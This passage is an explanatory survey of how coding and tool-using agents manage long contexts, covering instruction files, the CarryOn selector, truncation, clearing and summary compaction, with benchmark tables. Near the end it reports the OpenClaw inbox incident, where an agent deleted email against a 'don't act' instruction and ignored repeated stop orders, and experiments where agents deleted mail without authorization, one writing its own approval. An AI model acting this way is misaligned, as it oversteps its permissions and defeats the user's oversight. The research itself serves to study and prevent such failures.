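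The files changed how the agents worked. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains the cost. But the project overviews did not reduce the number of steps they took to reach the first file that needed changing. GPT-5.1 mini took more steps with an overview, partly because it searched for the instruction file and read it, sometimes repeatedly, when its contents were already in the context.

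A smaller trial, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), also found no improvement in correctness across two agents and three Python projects, though it could only rule out benefits larger than 10 to 15 points. One way of selecting the material reduced needless runs of the full test suite.

The evidence on cost is mixed. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which an AGENTS.md file cut costs by about 20 percent. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) ran the same tasks with and without the file and counted tokens. Neither experiment checked whether the code was correct. An agent can use fewer tokens because it knows where to look or because it tests less, and a token count alone does not show which happened.

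All this suggests keeping the files short and limited to what the agent could not find itself. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only requirements that the project's README lacks, such as unusual conventions. Anthropic gave similar advice in 2026, which was to describe the project's purpose briefly and use most of the file for its pitfalls. The trials measured whether the code passed its tests, so they provide little evidence about a rule like "ask before deleting", which can be worth including even if it never raises a score.

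### Retrieving from the agent's own history

After enough steps, the agent's own history also becomes too large to show in full. A summary can shorten it but may lose an exact account number or file path. The harness can instead keep the whole history in an archive and retrieve pieces of it at each step. *CarryOn* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a context manager that does this.

CarryOn stores the agent's progress separately from its evidence. At every step, the model writes its next action and updates a state that records its progress. The state has five fields: what is done, what is still open, what to do next, whether the task requires an answer, and which APIs the agent has already inspected. It is limited to 128 words and punctuation marks. The evidence consists of verbatim fragments of past tool observations, such as a single contact from a list. Each fragment is stored with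 the action that produced it and a reference to the step it came from.

In the notation used earlier, the working context at step $t$ is

$$z_t = \text{Compose}(q, m_t, W_t, R_t)$$

where $q$ is the task, $m_t$ the state, $W_t$ the selected older evidence and $R_t$ the most recent interactions. System instructions and tool definitions come on top.

A small model of 0.6 billion parameters, the selector, chooses $W_t$. It reads the task, the latest observation $o_t$ and an old fragment $u$, and gives the fragment two scores. The relevance score $r_t(u)$ serves to rank fragments against each other. The next-use probability $p_t(u)$, between 0 and 1, estimates whether the agent will use the fragment in its very next action. The packing rule then works as follows:

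1. Include the latest interaction, or the latest two if the model's last reply contained an invalid action or a faulty state update.
2. Subtract its length from a budget $B$ of 16,384 characters.
3. Go through the older fragments from the highest $r_t(u)$ down, adding each one that fits in the remaining space and skipping any that doesn't. Call the result $P_t$.
4. Add every fragment left over whose $p_t(u)$ is at least $\tau = 0.5$, even if this exceeds the budget.

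With $U_t$ for all the older fragments, the selected evidence is

$$W_t = P_t \cup \{\,u \in U_t \setminus P_t : p_t(u) \ge \tau\,\}$$

Suppose the latest interaction takes up 6,384 characters, which leaves 10,000, and the three best older fragments are 7,000, 5,000 and 2,500 characters long. The rule takes the first, skips the second because it no longer fits, and takes the third. If the skipped fragment has a next-use probability of 0.6, step 4 adds it anyway, and the evidence grows to 20,884 characters. The threshold mattered in a run where the agent had to text the name of a recipe to the user's husband. His contact record no longer fit, but CarryOn added it because its next-use probability was 0.695, and the agent sent the message. CarryOn made such additions at 4.4 percent of steps on AppWorld, one of the three benchmarks used.

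CarryOn repeats the selection at every step, so a fragment can leave the context and return. In the paper's payment example, the agent has to send $20 to each of seven coworkers. It finds their account records at step 9, but the balance is too low. At step 21 it reads the details of a payment card. The card record stays in the context through step 25, drops out, and returns at step 29 because its relevance score has risen high enough. The agent copies the card's details to register it, adds $100 to the balance, and has paid all seven coworkers by step 33. The state only has to record whom to pay and how much, since the account and card numbers are copied exactly from the evidence.

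The selector learned from successful runs on the benchmarks' training tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 annotated these runs with the progress at each point and cited the earlier steps that supported it. Steps that it cited, or that supplied something for a later action, became positive examples $u^+$, and the rest became weak negatives $u^-$. Training lowers the loss

$$\log\left(1 + \exp(\gamma + r^- - r^+)\right), \qquad \gamma = 0.2$$

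which pushes the score $r^+$ of a useful step above the score $r^-$ of an unused one. A second stage also trains the next-use probability, with a label for whether the next action used the step.

### What selection gained, and what it cost

Li and colleagues tested CarryOn with three models on AppWorld (168 tasks across simulated everyday apps), OfficeBench (95 tasks with documents, calendars and spreadsheets) and the telecom part of Tau2 (40 customer-support conversations). Averaged over the nine combinations of benchmark and model, it completed 75.7 percent of tasks, 13.3 points more than showing the full history. The next best method, SWE-Pruner, which removes irrelevant parts of tool observations, scored 6.7 points lower than CarryOn. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed by CarryOn and three simple methods. "Similarity" shows the model the four past interactions that embedding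 search ranks highest, plus the latest one.

| Benchmark and model | Full history | Last five interactions | Similarity | CarryOn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.5 | 42.9 | 11.9 | 79.8 |
| AppWorld, Qwen3.8-27B | 65.5 | 53.6 | 44.0 | 84.5 |
| AppWorld, Gemma-4-31B | 53.6 | 48.8 | 28.6 | 72.0 |
| OfficeBench, Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.2 | 57.9 | 49.5 | 69.5 |
| OfficeBench, Qwen3.8-27B | 66.3 | 53.7 | 51.6 | 66.3 |
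| OfficeBench, Gemma-4-31B | 51.6 | 54.7 | 34.7 | 66.3 |
| Tau2 Telecom, Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.0 | 72.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 |
| Tau2 Telecom, Qwen3.8-27B | 80.0 | 87.5 | 72.5 | 90.0 |
| Tau2 Telecom, Gemma-4-31B | 62.5 | 60.0 | 35.0 | 77.5 |

Similarity search did worse than no selection in every row. It also did worse each time than keeping the last five interactions. Both methods kept five interactions, so a shortage of material cannot be the whole reason. One likely cause is that similarity to the task doesn't reliably identify what the agent needs for its next action. A request to pay coworkers resembles other steps about coworkers and payments, but has little in common with a list of card details. Another likely cause is that the agent can't tell from scattered old steps what it has already done. On AppWorld with Claude, the agent made 7,284 calls with similarity search and 2,727 with the full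 history, which would fit an agent that keeps repeating finished work. The last five interactions are at least consecutive. The similarity-search baseline also had no equivalent of CarryOn's state, so its scores do not show that embeddings would fail as part of a better system.

Counting tokens alone would flatter a method that fails early and cheaply. Li and colleagues therefore measure *normalized cost per success*. Let $C$ be the total number of model calls and $T$ the total number of tokens over all tasks, including failed ones, and let $s$ be the number of tasks completed. With FH marking the same figures for the full history,

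$$\text{NCS} = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{C/s}{C^{\text{FH}}/s^{\text{FH}}} + \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{T/s}{T^{\text{FH}}/s^{\text{FH}}}$$

The full history scores 1 by definition, and lower scores are better. On AppWorld with Claude, similarity search completed 20 tasks with 7,284 calls and 55.5 million tokens. Per success, it used 9.7 times as many calls and 7.3 times as many tokens as the full history, for a score of 8.5. CarryOn completed 134 tasks with 3,098 calls and 24.9 million tokens, for a score of 0.56. Over the nine settings, CarryOn averaged 0.79.

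The measure excludes the tokens that the small selector reads. It also counts all other tokens equally, although providers charge less for the beginning of a prompt when it is unchanged. CarryOn rebuilds its evidence at every step, so it may benefit less from that discount than an agent that only appends to its history.

Other methods did better than CarryOn in some settings. On Tau2 with Claude, CarryOn only matched the full history's success rate and cost 12 percent more per success. Its success rate there was 75 percent, compared with 80 percent for LLMLingua-2, a method that deletes less informative words. On AppWorld with Qwen, CarryOn had the best success rate but cost 63 percent more per success than the full history, because the agent made more than twice as many calls. On AppWorld with Gemma, SWE-Pruner cost less per success than CarryOn. With Claude on the same benchmark, CarryOn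 solved 134 tasks and SWE-Pruner 133, but CarryOn solved fewer of the hard ones, 41 to 46. The researchers ran each setting once, so differences this small could reverse on a second run.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the learned selection. On AppWorld with Claude, replacing the selector with a rule that packs the most recent fragments lowered success from 79.8 to 76.2 percent, a difference of six tasks. Removing the short record of progress lowered it to 66.1 percent. On Tau2, most histories fitted within the budget, so the selector had a choice to make in only 13 of 120 runs. None of those were Gemma runs, yet success with Gemma rose from 62.5 to 77.5 percent. The record of progress therefore seems to account for more of the improvement than the relevance scores do. The record is also easier to copy, because the selector needs successful runs to learn from, and Li and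 colleagues trained a separate one for each benchmark.

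## Compression: shortening the history without losing the task

CarryOn keeps the whole history in an archive and selects from it at every step. Most harnesses do something simpler: they let the working context grow until it reaches a limit, replace the older part with something shorter, and let it grow again. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, write this as a rule. The harness first appends the newest action and observation to the working context,

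$$\bar z_{t+1} = z_t \oplus (a_t, o_t)$$

and then checks the length against the budget $B$:

$$z_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \bar z_{t+1} & \text{if } \kappa(\bar z_{t+1}) \le B \\ C(\bar z_{t+1}; B) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$C$ is the compressor. Harnesses normally leave the system instructions out of it, and many also keep the latest steps word for word.

Each compaction after the first summarizes the previous summary along with the steps since. The agent from the earlier arithmetic has 10,000 tokens of fixed material and adds 2,000 per step. If its harness replaces the history with a 3,000-token summary whenever the context would exceed 60,000 tokens, it compacts before steps 27, 51, 75 and 99. The 100 calls then send 3.5 million tokens instead of 10.9 million, and the four calls that write summaries add about 250,000. But a fact from step 5 is visible at step 100 only if all four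 summaries keep it. If each summary independently had a 90 percent chance of keeping it, the chance that all four would is about 66 percent.

### Five ways to shorten a history

Truncation drops the oldest material and keeps the rest word for word. It needs no extra model call, and the same history always gives the same result. According to OpenAI's *Context Engineering - Short-Term Memory Management with Sessions* (2025), an ID or a constraint disappears abruptly once it is old enough, and one huge tool observation among the recent steps can still overflow the window. OpenAI's example code measures history in turns, each made up of a user message and everything up to the next one. This suits customer support, but an agent that works for 100 steps on one request has only one turn, so the code would never cut anything.

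Clearing keeps the record of tool calls but replaces old observations with a short placeholder. If the harness keeps the last $M$ observations, the model at step $t$ sees the observation from step $i$ as

$$o_i' = \begin{cases} o_i & \text{for } t - i \le M \\ \text{placeholder} & \text{for } t - i > M \end{cases}$$

Clearing old observations saves the most tokens when observations make up most of the history. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) found that observations made up about 84 percent of the tokens in an average step of SWE-agent, a research harness for programming tasks. At that share, clearing all but the last ten observations would cut the example agent's call at step 100 from 208,000 tokens to about 58,000. Tool calls and reasoning still accumulate, so clearing only delays the point at which the agent reaches the context limit.

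Token pruning deletes individual tokens. LLMLingua-2 uses a small model to decide whether to keep or delete each token, which leaves the original words with gaps between them. A reader can often fill these gaps in ordinary prose, but not in an account number or a file path.

In self-summarization, the default in most coding agents, the harness prompts the agent's own model to summarize the work so far, then starts a fresh context with the summary. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, prompts for what the agent has done, what it is working on, which files it is changing, what comes next, which user constraints should persist, and why it made its main technical decisions. OpenClaw, another open-source agent, has the model fill in a fixed form with similar headings and update it at later compactions. Summaries can preserve old decisions that truncation would lose, but each one requires a long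 model call, and OpenAI warns that a wrong statement in a summary can poison the context.

A smaller model can write the summary at lower cost. In the *ACON* tests (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), compression cost $0.045 per task with GPT-4.1, $0.014 with GPT-4.1 mini, and $0.0004 with a 14-billion-parameter model trained for the job. However, the smaller model may select the wrong information for the larger one to work from.

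### What providers offer

Anthropic and OpenAI both run compaction on their own servers. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes two versions, both in beta. In one, the application chooses when to request a summary. It can continue working while the model writes the summary, and can keep the last few turns word for word. In the other, the interface compacts automatically once the input passes a threshold. On Amazon's cloud platform, this threshold defaults to 150,000 tokens and can't be set below 50,000, according to AWS's *Compaction*. Developers can replace the summary prompt with their own.

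According to Anthropic's *Context editing*, clearing is a separate feature that starts by default when the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens and leaves only the three most recent tool results. Developers can exempt particular tools. They can also set a minimum amount to clear each time, because changing old text makes the next call more expensive. The page recommends summaries for tasks that leave files or reports outside the conversation, and advises against them when the agent must recall early details precisely or track the exact values of many variables.

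In 2025, Anthropic reported that clearing alone improved performance on an internal search benchmark by 29 percent. In a 100-turn web-search test, clearing cut token use by 84 percent and let agents finish tasks on which they would otherwise have run out of context.

OpenAI's interface also compacts at a threshold or on request. The main difference is that OpenAI returns the compacted state encrypted and does not intend people to read it. The developer of the dinner agent could not check whether it still contained the rule about deposits, and would have to test the agent's behaviour instead. Evaluators can also use providers' compaction services through Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing tool, which compacts at 90 percent of the window by default, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*.

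### Summaries compared with simple removal

Summarizing costs more than truncation or clearing, so it has to work better to be worth using. Lindenbauer and colleagues compared clearing with summarizing on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The clearing version kept the last ten observations. The summarizing version condensed 21 steps at a time and kept the last ten intact. The table shows the percentage of issues solved and the average cost per issue.

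| Model | Full history | Clearing | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0, $1.12 | 15.0, $0.55 | 16.0, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 23.0, $0.51 | 24.6, $0.46 | 24.8, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4, $1.29 | 54.8, $0.61 | 53.8, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8, $0.41 | 35.6, $0.18 | 36.0, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 40.4, $0.56 | 36.4, $0.24 | 31.4, $0.25 |

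Agents solved about as many issues with clearing as with summaries, and clearing was cheaper in four of the five rows. The paper concludes that neither method significantly reduces the solve rate, but it reports both drops in the last row as significant, including a nine-point drop with summaries.

Writing the summaries accounted for up to 7.2 percent of the cost. Agents also tended to take more steps with summaries. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, they averaged 52 steps with summaries and 44 with clearing. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that summaries obscure signs of failure that would otherwise make the agent stop. With Qwen3-32B, however, clearing lengthened the runs.

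A harness can also combine the two methods. In a test on 50 issues, clearing observations from the start and writing a summary only after 43 new steps, instead of 21, cost 7 percent less than clearing alone and 11 percent less than summaries alone. The combination was less economical when the summary still came after 21 steps. The right settings depend on the harness. In OpenHands, another coding agent, clearing worked well only when it kept 58 observations. The researchers suggest this is because OpenHands leaves failed attempts in the history, while SWE-agent removes some of them.

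Min and colleagues compared summaries with truncation on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps. They ran the open model MiniMax-M3 on 147 tasks with OpenClaw's summary prompt. Truncation matched or slightly beat summaries at budgets of 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens. Summaries won only at the tightest budget, where the model completed 72.8 percent of tasks with summaries and 42.2 percent with truncation. Both results were below those with the full history. The finding is not very stable. On AppWorld's 168 test tasks, with a budget of about 4,000 tokens, summaries beat truncation with MiniMax-M3 but lost to it with Kimi K2.7 Code. In Kang and colleagues' earlier test on the same 168 tasks, GPT-4.1 completed 45.8 percent with truncation, 43.5 percent with plain summaries and 56.0 percent with the full history.

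### Losing the place in the task

An agent given a summary of the whole task can do worse than one given only the last few steps. Min and colleagues propose that the agent loses its place. A sequence of actions and results shows what the agent has just done, what it was about to do and whether the task is finished, but with a summary the agent has to work these out from a description. The usual explanation for damage from compression, lost facts, fits this result poorly because the agent can look up almost any fact again in AppWorld, and truncation discards far more facts than a summary does.

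In one test, the researchers started from an agent's last decision before it finished the task and sampled ten next actions with each of three contexts: the full history, a truncated history and a summary. At a budget of 2,000 tokens, the agent ended the task in 44.6 percent of samples with the summary, 66.6 percent with the full history and 77.2 percent with truncation. With the summary, it more often kept acting or added an answer when the task required none.

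Another test measures how much recent events still influence the agent after a summary has absorbed them. At each decision point, the researchers sampled 24 next actions under several versions of the context and compared the resulting distributions of API calls, $p$, with the distribution under the full history, $q$. They used the total variation distance,

$$\text{TV}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_a \lvert p(a) - q(a) \rvert$$

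which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no action in common. After correction for sampling noise, the distances were:

| How the context presents the newest stretch of history | Distance from full-history behaviour |
|---|---|
| Word for word, after the previous summary | 0.149 |
| Absorbed into an updated summary | 0.233 |
| Left out, with only the previous summary | 0.289 |

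Leaving the new events out moves behaviour 0.140 further from behaviour under the full history than keeping them word for word does. Summarizing them removes 0.056 of that difference, or 40 percent. This comparison is close to *AMBER*'s criterion, which the researchers can apply because AppWorld histories are short enough to show in full. But behaviour under the full history isn't always best, since truncation was better at ending tasks.

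In the third test, the researchers restored the apps to their exact state at each of 590 compactions and let the agent continue for up to five actions, with the context from either before or after the compaction. They ran 4,640 of these continuations. With the compacted context, the agent's first action failed more often, by 0.108 failures per run. Repeated calls rose by only 0.031 at the first action, then by more at the second. This would fit an agent that acts on information it no longer has, gets an error, and then looks the information up again.

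These tests show how behaviour changes more clearly than they show why. Min and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effects of facts missing from the summary, progress that the summary misstates, and information that the model has but fails to use.

### Solving a task every time

An agent with an average success rate of 70 percent may solve the same 70 percent of tasks every time, or it may have a 70 percent chance of solving each task. To tell these apart, Min and colleagues ran every test task twice and counted the tasks the agent solved in both runs and those it solved in at least one. For $k$ runs, $\text{Pass}^k$ is the percentage of tasks solved in every run, and $\text{Pass@}k$ is the percentage solved in at least one. Over two runs, an agent that always solves the same 70 percent of tasks scores 70 on both measures, while an agent with a 70 percent chance on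 every task scores, on average, 49 on $\text{Pass}^2$ and 91 on $\text{Pass@}2$.

The table shows results, in percent, on the 168 test tasks. Hermes is another open-source agent with its own summary prompt. ACON and TRACE are prompts that a model improved by trial. The ACON row shows results for the first of its two versions.

| Context | MiniMax-M3, average | Both runs | At least one | Kimi K2.7 Code, average | Both runs | At least one |
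|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 85.7 | 77.4 | 94.0 | 82.7 | 73.8 | 91.7 |
| Truncation | 63.7 | 53.0 | 74.4 | 58.3 | 47.0 | 69.6 |
| LLMLingua-2 | 68.2 | 57.7 | 78.6 | 35.7 | 26.8 | 44.6 |
| OpenClaw summary | 71.4 | 59.5 | 83.3 | 46.1 | 33.3 | 58.9 |
| Hermes summary | 65.2 | 49.4 | 81.0 | 37.8 | 25.0 | 50.6 |
| ACON summary | 62.5 | 44.6 | 80.4 | 40.2 | 27.4 | 53.0 |
| TRACE summary | 77.1 | 67.3 | 86.9 | 84.5 | 79.2 | 89.9 |

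The gap between "both" and "at least one" is the share of tasks that the agent solved in only one of the two runs. With MiniMax-M3, it was 16.6 points for the full history, 23.8 for OpenClaw's summaries and 31.6 for Hermes's. Compression therefore leaves the agent unable to solve some tasks and makes it solve others only some of the time. That may be tolerable for someone who checks the result and can start again, but an agent that pays deposits can't redo the task.

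Even with the full history, one task in six came out differently on a second attempt, so a lead of two or three points from a single run is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

### Teaching the summarizer what to keep

OpenClaw's and Hermes's prompts are the work of people who had to guess what an agent would need later. Kang and colleagues' method, ACON, lets failures show what was missing:

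1. Run the agent on training tasks, once with the full history and once with compression.
2. Pick out the tasks that it solved only with the full history.
3. Have a model compare the two contexts for each of these tasks and describe what the compressed one lacked.
4. Have the model rewrite the summary guidelines accordingly, in several versions, and keep the one that works best on those tasks.

A second round identifies which information the agent used in successful compressed runs and rewrites the guidelines to produce shorter output. The rewriting cost less than $2 per benchmark, and the training runs for AppWorld cost about $20.

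On AppWorld with GPT-4.1, the plain summary had a success rate of 43.5 percent. The first round raised this to 51.2 percent and the second to 56.5, slightly above the full history's 56.0. The largest prompt shrank from about 9,900 tokens to 7,300. Compared with the full history, success rose from 80.7 to 86.0 percent on easy tasks but fell from 39.7 to 30.2 percent on hard ones. On OfficeBench, the second round lowered the score a little. In a test with a small compressor, the cost per AppWorld task fell from $0.33 to $0.29 before any discount for resent text. In a separate test on a local machine, each task took 88 seconds instead of 73.

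The guidelines did worse than truncation with both models when Min and colleagues tested them in their own set-up. One possible reason is that the guidelines tell the agent that its memory resets and that it must re-create variables before using them, but in this set-up variables persist between steps. Min and colleagues saw their own optimizer produce similar false rules, so they gave it the agent's system prompt to check its rules against.

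Their method, TRACE, judges each summary at the point where it enters the context instead of by the outcome of the whole task. An agent can fail despite a good summary, or recover from a bad one. The score $Q$ of a summary $s$ comes from the same before-and-after test:

$$Q(s) = -\left(\mathbb{E}[G_{\text{after}}(s)] - \mathbb{E}[G_{\text{before}}]\right)$$

where $G$ counts the failed or repeated actions in the next few steps. At 12 selected compactions, MiniMax-M3 wrote three summaries each. The optimizer then saw the best and the worst of each three, without the scores or the actions behind them, and wrote five new versions of the prompt. The researchers chose the version that solved the most development tasks in both of two runs.

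TRACE was the best compression method on average with both models, and with Kimi it beat the full history. Some of this advantage may come from facts about AppWorld in the winning prompt rather than from compression. These include which app holds contacts and payment cards, and the exact call that ends a task. The summaries can pass these facts to the agent as hints, which the full-history agent does not get.

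Better guidelines also make smaller summarizers more practical. Kang and colleagues trained three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on GPT-4.1's summaries. Agents that used these models as summarizers kept over 95 percent of their performance.

### Compaction in tasks that last for hours

These AppWorld experiments use budgets of a few thousand tokens, so they compact far earlier than a real coding agent would. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models at realistic lengths, with OpenCode as the harness throughout and tasks from three benchmarks. In PaperBench the agent writes code to replicate a research paper. In ProgramBench it rebuilds a program from its documentation and a copy that it can only run. In PostTrainBench it has ten hours and one GPU to train a small language model for a given test.

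Such runs are expensive, and the samples are small. They cover three papers, two programs, and six pairings of a small model with a test. Each task had two runs per setting, so a model's PaperBench score at one setting is based on about six runs.

The researchers first varied the threshold at which OpenCode requests a summary, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest setting, Claude Opus 4.6 compacted 4.9 times per run on average, GPT-5.4 15.1 times and GPT-5.3-Codex 27.7 times. At the highest, all three averaged two compactions or fewer. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely compacted at any setting, so its results are not very informative.

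The threshold made no measurable difference to Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, which both have windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored about 0.60 on PaperBench at thresholds of 260,000 and above, but only 0.38 at 160,000. Its ProgramBench score hardly changed, and the PostTrainBench results were too noisy to interpret.

The number of compactions doesn't explain this by itself. GPT-5.4 held up even in runs with 16 or more, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex declined from about eight onward. Salle and colleagues offer two explanations that they can't separate. Newer models may write better summaries and reorient themselves faster afterwards, or their training may have given them more practice at continuing from a summary.

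The second experiment held the threshold at 160,000 tokens and compared plain self-summarization with four variations on it. The table gives the PaperBench results.

| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-summarization | Baseline | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Self-summarization plus clearing of old tool outputs | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Self-summarization plus a full copy of the history on disk | Little change | Little change | 0.24 |
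| Older reasoning removed before the summary | No drop | 0.43 | No drop |
| Summary by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model | Little change | 0.43 | 0.18 |

No method clearly beat self-summarization on any of the three benchmarks. Two of the methods lowered some models' scores by up to 20 points but didn't hurt others, so a developer who changes the agent's model should test the compaction method again. Haiku's summaries worked for Opus, possibly because both models come from Anthropic, but failed with the OpenAI models. That failure doesn't contradict Kang and colleagues' results, because their small summarizers had optimized guidelines and, in most cases, were trained for the task.

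With so few runs, "no measurable difference" doesn't rule out moderate effects in either direction. The scores also count only runs that produced a valid submission, and failures were common on two of the benchmarks. For the million-token models, the thresholds ranged from only 16 to 38 percent of the window, while most harnesses wait to compress until it is around 90 percent full. Benchmark scores also don't measure whether the agent still knew the rules it had to follow, which the summaries often left out.

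### What the agent can read again

Salle and colleagues attribute the small effect on scores to the design of the benchmarks. The goal is fixed, nobody adds instructions along the way, and the agent's work is saved on disk. After a compaction, the agent can reopen its files and recover most of what the summary left out.

The same idea fits the other results. In the SWE-bench experiments, the code was on disk and both methods left the issue description in place, so replacing old observations with placeholders did little harm. In AppWorld, truncation is competitive because it keeps the recent steps exactly and the agent can query the apps again for the rest. This takes extra work, and GPT-4.1 needed 28 steps per task with truncation, compared with 16 with the full history. Truncation collapses at the tightest budget, probably because the agent loses its findings faster than it can look them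 up again.

The ranking changes when the history holds the only copy of answers the agent has already worked out, rather than search results it can fetch again. Kang and colleagues also had agents answer eight questions with a search tool and give all the answers together at the end. Truncation scored 0.293, plain summaries 0.376 and the full history 0.366. Summaries can also fail when nearly every detail matters. Salle and colleagues cite a test in which a GPT-5 agent with compaction scored 70.5 on a set of research questions, but 0.1 on a task whose answer depends on almost every line of the input.

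A developer can therefore sort the history by how the agent would get each part back. The dinner agent can reopen the nine restaurants' pages, so the harness can clear them early and save most of the 60,000 tokens. The reasons for rejecting six of the restaurants are only in the history, so they belong in a summary. The last few steps should stay word for word, because a summary loses much of their influence. The manager's instruction to ask before paying a deposit is also only in the history, but it is a dozen words long, so compressing it saves almost nothing and risks losing it.

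## How compression drops standing instructions

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete. Yue added, "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent started deleting email anyway. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts, including a screenshot with three orders to stop between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. The agent continued until Yue ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed its processes.

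Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. The real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and Yue wrote that the agent lost the instruction in the process.

This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. TechCrunch could not verify what had happened to the inbox, according to its article *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok*. Yue had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but told a reader that she might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored the later orders to stop. Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, Windows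 Central reports that it deleted hundreds of emails, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempted deletion.

### The inbox case as an experiment

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the situation with 460 emails totaling about 157,000 tokens. The agent ran on the open model gpt-oss-120b and had tools to list, read and delete email. The delete tool had no approval step. The user's request included "don't act until I tell you to". Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it with OpenClaw's summary prompt. A scripted user then wrote "Keep going" or something similar, and never authorized a deletion.

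The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any session. After compaction, it deleted email in 30 of 100 sessions. When the scripted user repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the number fell to 13.

The 100 sessions came from 20 runs, each continued with five different phrases, so there were only 20 different summaries, five of which kept the rule. The agent deleted email in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the rule (37 percent) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8 percent).

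The 13 failures after a reminder are a different problem, because the rule was in the agent's context. In one, the agent wrote its own approval-like statement and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool in the same turn.

### How often a summary keeps the rule

To measure the loss more widely, Wang and colleagues then wrote 15 standing instructions, such as "Don't open or read any file in the confidential folder" and a request for metric units. They added each one to the first user message of long histories from tool-using agents, research agents, and ordinary chat. The histories had about 100,000 tokens, or 220,000 for GPT-5.4 mini. After compaction, a judge model checked whether the shortened context still stated the instruction. The table gives the percentage of cases in which it did.

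| Compaction method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the last five turns | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLMLingua-2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Summary by Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Summary by Qwen3-30B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Summary by gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| Summary by gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
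| Summary by GPT-5.4 mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| Summary by GPT-5.4 mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

The paper's headline figure, 17 percent, is the plain average of these 24 numbers. It describes none of the methods well, because GPT-5.4 mini averages 50 percent and the rest average 6 percent.

The numbers in the chat column are so low partly because the researchers built each history by joining about 128 separate conversations. A summarizer has to infer that a rule from the first conversation still applies after the user has changed the subject many times. The summaries were also very short, with compaction shrinking the history by a factor of 182 on average, to a few hundred tokens.

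Summarizers were more likely to keep rules that appeared near the end of the history, close to the request for a summary. In the tool-use histories, gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt kept 36 percent of the rules from the first user message, 57 percent from the middle one and 80 percent from the last. Halving the history to 50,000 tokens raised retention from the first message to 59 percent and left retention from the last almost unchanged. Repeating a rule helps a little, though the benefit levels off by about 30 repetitions. Marking a rule as important raised one summarizer's retention from 9 to 22 percent, but no wording raised an open model's retention above about 38 percent.

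The researchers also asked a question with two possible answers, only one of which followed the rule. With the full history in view and the rule at the top, gpt-oss-120b chose that answer 59 to 71 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 percent when it had not been given the rule. Keeping the full history would therefore not have protected these rules very well either. When the researchers restated the rule directly after a compacted history, the model followed it at least 93 percent of the time.

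### What real coding sessions lose

Salle and colleagues found little effect of compaction on scores in long runs with OpenCode, but later summaries left out more of the task's rules. The ProgramBench prompt sets three rules: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of these rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though OpenCode prompts the model to include such rules.

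GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51. This difference may explain part of the rise in dropped rules over a run, because the models that compact most often also drop the most rules and produce most of the late summaries. Summarizing earlier summaries also adds to the loss.

Salle and colleagues studied 44 Claude Code sessions from actual users in which compaction had occurred. A model extracted 269 instructions that still applied at that point, and a judge compared them with the next summary. The summaries kept 81 percent of the instructions, or about 75 percent according to a second judge from another model family. They lost 6 percent of the requests for features, but 36 percent of the instructions on how to work and 37 percent of the exclusions, such as "don't touch X".

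This pattern fits the summarizer's task of recording what the next agent needs to continue, because an agent can continue without being told what it must not do. A dropped feature request may also still be visible in the half-finished code, while an instruction like "pause for review between phases" leaves no trace in any file.

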